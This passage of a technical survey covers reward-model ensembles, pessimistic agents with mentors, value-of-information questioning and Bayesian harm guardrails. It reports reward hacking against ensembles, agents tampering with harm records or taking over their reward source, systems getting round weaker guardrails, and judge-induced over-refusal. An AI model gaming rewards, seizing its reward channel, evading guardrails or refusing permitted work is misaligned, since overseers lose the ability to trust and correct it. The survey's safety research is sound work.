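This is one of the entropic risk measures from the theory of dynamic programming. Here β, which is unrelated to the β in inverse reward design, moves the result from the minimum (small β) to the mean (large β). For normally distributed rewards, the variance penalty is exactly the variance divided by 2β. Suppose eight of ten models give an answer 10 points and two give it 0, so that the mean is 8 and the variance 16:

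| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −8.0 |

At β = 0.5, the variance penalty gives a score of −8, far below the score from any of the ten models. The variance is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble. With five models, the estimate's typical error is about 71%.

Designers can also train a single reward model to be pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) does this by lowering the reward of answers that the current model would select, relative to answers from a reference policy, while still requiring the reward model to predict the human comparisons. On the same summarisation task, the share of selected summaries that beat human-written ones rose from 32.0% to 39.2%.

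The latest direct comparison of combination rules, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), found none clearly better than the mean. It used five judge models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The chosen answer was correct 10.8% of the time with the minimum, 10.8% with a penalty for disagreement, 10.0% with the mean and 7.5% with the best single judge. A perfect selector would have reached 36.7%. The test had little power to separate the rules because the small model that generated the answers rarely solved a problem.

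### Errors that the models share

All these rules rely on at least some models scoring a bad answer correctly. Suppose a padded answer deserves 2 points and a concise one deserves 5. If every model adds 4 to 6 points for the padded answer's length, its lowest score is at least 6. Ranking answers by their lowest score then puts the padded one first whenever the models score the concise one correctly.

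Eisenstein and colleagues observed errors of this kind. After training against an ensemble, a chat assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the combined judgement of several evaluators, and late in training the reward kept rising while accuracy on mathematics problems fell.

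Adding more models helps only with errors that they don't share. If J models have errors of equal size with an average correlation ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent models. At a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than two. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading language models from seven families and found that they provided about two independent votes' worth of information. Better methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that as more reward models are averaged, the trained policy approaches the best policy for their shared average reward. If that average is biased, the policy converges to the wrong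 target.

Comparing the models' scores cannot reveal an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab show that adding some amount to the assumed true quality of each answer, and subtracting the same amount from every model's error, leaves the scores unchanged. The scores therefore fit both accounts of quality equally well, and only outside evidence, such as a human check or a known correct answer, can distinguish them.

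Shared errors can also make models too cautious. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with another model judging the answers. The judges tended to doubt correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. Under a strict majority vote of five judges, the two trained models refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known.

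The verdicts on only twelve correct training answers about former states determined most of this effect. In one experiment, Yue and Vance copied a more lenient judge's verdicts but set those twelve by hand. One model then refused 5% of the capitals when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all were rejected. A person could have prevented most of the loss by checking those twelve verdicts, but would have needed to know which ones to check.

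### When a question is worth its cost

Asking a person can provide the evidence that no rule for combining candidates can supply. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes asking when the expected improvement from the answer exceeds the cost of the question. For a question with possible answers y, the improvement is

$$\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid y]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

where U(a) is the value of action a.

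Suppose the robot in the unfamiliar-ground example can ask whether the ground is lava and will get a correct answer. Knowing the answer, it would cross harmless ground at a cost of 5 and go round lava at a cost of 9. The question is worth 0.96 if the probability of lava is 1%, 3.84 at 4%, where the robot is undecided between the routes, and 2 at 50%. Uncertainty about the ground is greatest at 50%, but the question is worth less there than at 4% because the robot would take the detour without asking and be right half the time.

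Under the worst-case rule, the robot never asks here. If the answer is "lava", it takes the detour anyway and also incurs the penalty for asking, so asking lowers its worst-case result. Under minimax regret, the robot asks whenever that penalty is less than 4, the most that an unnecessary detour can waste.

An agent can also act first and let the user correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes the value of such corrections when it compares acting with asking. Acting first makes sense for a draft email, which the user can change, but not when the agent might enter lava, because a later correction can't undo that.

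*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that asks the designer the questions expected to reveal most about the true reward. In the paper's example, Alice adjusts a flight-booking agent until it picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop, but forgets to penalise overnight flights. The system then asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would book a $6 overnight flight and another that would book an $8 daytime flight. Her choice of the $8 flight shows that she prefers to avoid overnight flights, which the best flight in training did not reveal. In simulations, as few as five small questions led to better decisions in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design.

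Questions about a training environment without lava can't reveal how the true reward treats lava. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) therefore collects environments that the agent meets in use and asks about those too. In a test that added new features in stages, the agent learned to handle them after about 40 updates. The questions required comparing reward functions by their weights, and a program that knew the true reward answered them. People would find this harder.

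### Acting before the answer arrives

Liampas's agent plans cautiously while it is still learning. It took more predictable routes than an agent that planned with the mean reward, but it often stayed near its starting point and earned much less until it was almost certain of the true reward. The shortfall then largely disappeared.

Subtracting the variance from the average reward worked best of the four settings Liampas tried, but it can make the agent choose an action that is worse under every candidate reward function. Suppose two candidates are equally likely, and one action is worth 0 under the first and 20 under the second, while another is worth −10 under both. With a penalty equal to the variance, the first action scores 10 − 100 = −90 and the second scores −10, so the agent chooses the second. Scoring each action by its minimum reward avoids this mistake, provided the reference point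 is sensible.

An agent can also let a person take over until it has an answer, which designers also do when the uncertainty is about the world instead of the goal. Otherwise, the agent has to count the delay against the benefit of asking. For a robot that maximizes expected reward, the answer is worth 3.8 if the unfamiliar ground has a 5% chance of being lava. If each minute of waiting reduces the reward by 1, the robot should wait if the answer will take three minutes, but take the detour at once if the answer will take five.

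## Caution over the theories the evidence leaves plausible

An agent that can't wait for an answer must act on its current beliefs. In several designs, the agent uses its posterior to decide which candidate environments are plausible enough to consider, then plans for the worst of them.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that ranks its world models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds β. It then follows the policy with the best worst case among them:

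$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}}\ V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the set of models that the agent has kept, and $V_{\nu}^{\pi}$ is the expected discounted return of policy π if model ν is true. In the delivery example, β decides which sites count:

| β | Sites kept | Fast | Careful | Halt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | A | 100 | 80 | 50 | Fast |
| 0.95 | A and B | 60 | 70 | 50 | Careful |
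| 0.99 | A, B and C | −400 | 40 | 50 | Halt |

The chance-constrained rule made the same choices as the worst-case rule at 90%, 95% and 99%, but the two rules can differ. With ten equally likely sites and β at 0.85, the agent keeps nine. A policy that fails at just one of those nine, and is safe at the dropped site, meets a 90% chance constraint but has a terrible worst case.

The agent's models may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the agent doesn't assume that situations recur or that it can undo its mistakes. Cohen and Hutter note that the robust planning methods from 2005 require roughly accurate transition probabilities everywhere. An agent could obtain these only by visiting the failure states it is supposed to avoid.

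A pessimistic agent explores little, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent decides whether to let the mentor choose the action:

1. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor's policy at random from its posteriors.
2. It calculates what that mentor would earn in that world.
3. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case return by more than a random positive margin. It also defers if its own worst-case return is zero.

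Suppose the mentor is a remote human driver who would earn 85 at site A, 75 at B and 45 at C, and the agent knows these returns. At β = 0.99 the agent's own worst-case return is 50, from Halt. If the margin is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 200, the agent defers 17.5% of the time when it draws A, 12.5% when it draws B and never when it draws C. Overall it defers on about 17% of steps.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the return of the agent's own policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. If the mentor's policy kept looking much better, the agent would keep deferring and observing the results. Its plausible models would then come to agree on that policy's return, and the agent could follow the policy without deferring.

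The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½. However high β is, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent should outperform many human mentors, because people often miss patterns that their evidence makes 99% certain.

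These results require the agent's models to include the true environment and the mentor's actual policy, each with a prior probability above zero. They also hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent needs. In environments where one mistake can be permanent, no agent can have a general guarantee of low regret. The agent is also an idealisation, since calculating its posterior is feasible only for very simple collections of models.

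### Events that have never happened before

The main safety result concerns unprecedented events. For any event E, such as the robot driving down a staircase, if β is high enough, the agent will probably never cause E unless the mentor has already caused it. The designers don't need to describe E or even think of it.

The proof uses an imaginary world model that matches the true environment until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, the imaginary model and the true one predict the same observations, so no data can change the ratio of their probabilities, as with sites A and C when the logs contain no wet ramps. If the agent keeps the imaginary model, any policy that causes E immediately has a worst-case return of zero. The agent prefers any policy with a worst case above zero, and defers if there is none. True rewards must stay above some positive number, so that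 zero is worse than any reward the agent receives.

The kept models leave out less than 1 − β of the total probability, so they include any model with more than that. The probability that the agent ever breaks the precedent is therefore at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

where $w_E$ is the prior probability of the imaginary model. If $w_E$ is one in 1,000, a β of 0.99 gives a limit of 10, which says nothing about a probability. A β of 0.99999 gives a limit of 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which could raise the probability of the true environment before the agent takes over. Checking whether E has happened must also be simple enough for the agent's models to do it.

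The guarantee applies to good events as well as bad ones. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing the first fatal accident of some kind may also avoid producing the first cure for a disease, if the corresponding imaginary model has a similar prior. The agent can still improve on the mentor in familiar ways, as in the coin example.

### The most worrying plausible theory

Designers can apply the same idea to harm alone and leave reward to another system. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail, a program that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks it if the risk is too high. The paper considers several theories that are compatible with the evidence and assumes that one is correct, though nobody knows which. Averaging the theories' estimates of harm can give a lower figure than the correct theory does, whereas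 the highest estimate is always at least as high as the correct one.

Real theories are not equally plausible, so the guardrail keeps those with enough posterior probability compared with the theories ranked above them:

$$I^{\alpha} = \Big\{\, i : P(i \mid D) \ \ge\ \alpha \sum_{j \le i} P(j \mid D) \Big\}$$

Here D is the data so far, and the theories are numbered from most to least probable. A smaller α keeps more theories in the set. If α is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the true theory stays in the set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it stays, the set's highest estimate of the probability of harm is at least the true probability.

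Suppose the delivery company first considered the three sites equally likely, then updated on its logs and arrived at the same probabilities as before, 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. With a prior of 1/3 and δ at 5%, α must be below 0.0167. Site C's probability of 0.02 is above that limit, so the site stays in the set.

| α | Sites in the set | Highest harm, Fast | Highest harm, Careful | Probability that the bound always holds |
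|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | A, B and C | 40% | 1.5% | at least 95% |
| 0.05 | A and B | 1% | 0.2% | at least 85% |
| 0.10 | A | 0.1% | 0.05% | at least 70% |

With a 2% limit on harm, the guardrail blocks Fast only at the smallest α. A guardrail that used the average harm rate would allow Fast, because Fast's average is 0.97%.

The guarantee holds because the evidence rarely counts heavily against the true theory. Let W be 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability. When the true theory generates the data, Bayes' rule implies that W does not rise on average from one observation to the next. Bengio and colleagues compare W to a share price from which nobody can expect to profit. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, a buyer could profit on average by holding the share until it did and then selling, so the chance must be at most 5%.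 With a prior of 1/3, W starts at 3, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 60, where the posterior is 0.0167. Any theory with a posterior of at least α is in the set, because the sum in the definition never exceeds 1.

This argument allows each observation to depend on earlier ones, including on the agent's own actions. For independent observations from a fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues give a simpler method that uses the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability. Its bound holds only after enough data, and nobody knows in advance how much is enough. In the delivery example, the method uses C for Fast, which gives a harm probability of 40%. For Careful it uses A, which gives 0.05%, and that is 30 times too low if the robot is at C.

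### Ten arms that may explode

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden pattern determines which features add to an arm's average reward. The agent initially treats all 1,024 possible patterns as equally likely and learns from the rewards it receives. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with the highest average reward are also the most dangerous. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each.

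The guardrail blocked almost every action when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward, while explosions were frequent when α was close to 1 because it blocked few actions. With intermediate values of α, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the posterior average, sometimes doing better on both reward and explosions and sometimes worse on both. The simpler method was about as conservative as the guardrail with a very small α, although its assumption of independent data did not hold here.

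Each pattern in this test has a prior of 1/1,024, so a formal 95% guarantee would require α below about 0.00005. With larger values, the bounds held more often than the theory guarantees, but mainly for the less dangerous actions. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated that chance.

The limit on harm per step matters too. A guardrail given the true pattern still allowed many explosions when the limit was a 10% risk per step. An agent that took that risk 25 times would have a 93% chance of an explosion.

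Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit over-caution. However much data is collected, some simple theory may still fit it and predict harm from a harmless action. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour. Suppose one theory gives a ramp crossing a 50% chance of harm and another gives it none. Ten harmless crossings by the mentor would multiply the odds of the second theory over the first by 1,024. Such demonstrations don't help with actions the mentor never takes.

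A richer collection of theories makes the problem worse, because it usually leaves less prior probability for the true one. If the true theory's prior is one in a million, a 95% guarantee requires α below one in 20 million. The guardrail then has to search a much larger set for the most worrying theory each time the agent proposes an action. In practice a neural network would have to approximate these calculations, and the agent might find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

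### Hazards with few observations

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) builds a credal set, meaning a set of probability distributions that the evidence leaves plausible, without using a prior. The set contains every distribution that explains the data at least α times as well as the best-fitting one. The method then chooses the action with the best tail average under the least favourable distribution in the set.

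Suppose a car has crossed a hazardous patch ten times without crashing. The best-fitting crash probability is zero. If the true crash probability is p, the chance of ten safe crossings is $(1-p)^{10}$, so at α = 0.05 the set includes every p up to about 26%. After 100 safe crossings, the upper limit falls to about 3%.

Löhr and colleagues tested this in a simulated driving task. A short route crosses three hazardous cells, and about 27% of drives on it crash. A longer route is safe but has a lower average reward. The agents had to plan from a fixed dataset that covered the ordinary cells well but contained only a few observations of each hazardous cell.

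| Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximises average reward using the best-fitting probabilities | Always takes the short route |
| Maximises the tail average using the best-fitting probabilities | Takes the short route until the data include a crash |
| Maximises the worst tail average over the credal set | Never crashes, however few the observations |

The second agent failed because it guarded against bad luck but ignored its uncertainty about the crash rate. If each hazardous cell causes a crash 10% of the time, the agent has about a 35% chance of crossing one ten times without crashing. If it then believes the risk is zero, the tail average of that risk is no worse than the ordinary average.

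By its own standard, the cautious agent in this task should avoid the hazardous cells even when it knows their true crash rate. The test therefore doesn't measure how much reward the agent would lose by avoiding rarely observed cells that are safe. Löhr and colleagues also give no formal guarantee that their sets contain the true distribution.

Their method for image classifiers widens the set when few training images resemble the new one. On medical images with added distortions, it matched or beat the other methods on tail-average loss at every level of distortion, with little increase in average loss. It measures resemblance using a neural network's internal representation, so it could miss a difference that the network doesn't represent.

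### Recorded harm and actual harm

A guardrail learns about harm from records, which may be wrong. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories that differ only in what "harm" means. In one, it means that harm occurred, and in the other, that someone recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so more data doesn't change their relative probabilities.

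If the recording system fails, the data favour the wrong theory. Suppose a robot causes harm in 40% of its runs, and someone disconnects the sensor that records it. The log then shows no harm in the next ten runs. This has a probability of 0.6% under the theory that the log records actual harm, but close to 100% under the theory that only recorded harm counts. The odds therefore shift towards the second theory by a factor of about 165.

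With a small enough α, both theories probably stay in the plausible set until the first failure. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. Once an attempt succeeds, the guardrail loses this protection, because the false records may remove the correct theory from the set.

Cohen and Hutter discuss a similar problem with rewards. If an operator types in the agent's reward, the agent may come to believe its reward is whatever number someone enters at the keyboard. The best policy under that model includes taking over the source of the reward. A first takeover would be an unprecedented event, so their guarantee would cover it if β were high enough.

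### A guardrail for other AI systems

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose Scientist AI, a system that explains data and answers questions but has no goals of its own. One part generates theories about the world, and another estimates the probability of an answer by averaging over those theories. They argue that ordinary training can settle on one explanation when several fit equally well, which makes the trained model's predictions overconfident.

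As a guardrail, the system would consider the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the risk that a proposed action breaks the rule under at least one of them, and block the action if the risk is too high. It could also refer difficult cases to people. The proposal describes both averaging over interpretations and rejecting any action that is dangerous under a sufficiently plausible one, and the two methods can lead to different decisions about the same action.

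Suppose a hospital tells a delivery robot not to disturb patients. There is a 5% chance that the hospital means the robot must never enter a ward at night, and a 95% chance that a quiet night delivery is fine. Averaging over the two interpretations gives the delivery a 5% risk of breaking the rule, so a guardrail with a 10% limit allows it. Another guardrail might check each interpretation with a probability above 1% and reject any action that at least one of them forbids. That guardrail would block the delivery.

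In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would fine-tune an existing language model to generate explanations and estimate risks. In the longer term, they would train a new system from scratch, so that it doesn't imitate human goals. They say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks, because otherwise the system could get round it. The guardrail should also reject questions that assume something almost impossible. The probability of harm given an impossible event is undefined, so any answer would be consistent with the training objective.

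### Whether the predictor itself is safe

A guardrail is useless if it deliberately underestimates harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a predictor is unlikely to do this if training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. The training data also distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them.

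They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit. Their main theorem is

$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \ \le\ C \times R$$

At each level of training loss, some share of randomly initialised predictors may be dangerous. R is the largest such share across all levels, and C is the largest factor by which training increases the share at any level. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

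The theorem follows almost directly from these definitions, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny for harms that require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of them. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and a single mistaken belief about which messages are harmful could cause many of these errors together. Failing to find dangerous predictors would not prove that R is small, although finding many would show that it is large.

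The guardrail in this design uses the predictor's overall estimate of harm, not the highest estimate among plausible theories. It withholds any answer that would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount compared with giving no answer. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so the test responds mainly to relative increases in risk. Raising the risk from 1% to 2% adds 0.7 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.01% to 0.1% adds 2.3. A threshold of 1 would allow the first increase and block the second, although the first adds about eleven times as much risk.

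The design assumes that giving no answer is safe, which may be false in an emergency. The risks from many individually acceptable answers could also add up to an unacceptable total, so Bengio and colleagues require a separate check on the whole deployment.

They measure safety by the posterior probability of harm and leave open whether the data are good enough for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards. An honest predictor with the delivery company's probabilities would report Fast's average harm rate of 0.97%, even if the robot were at site C.
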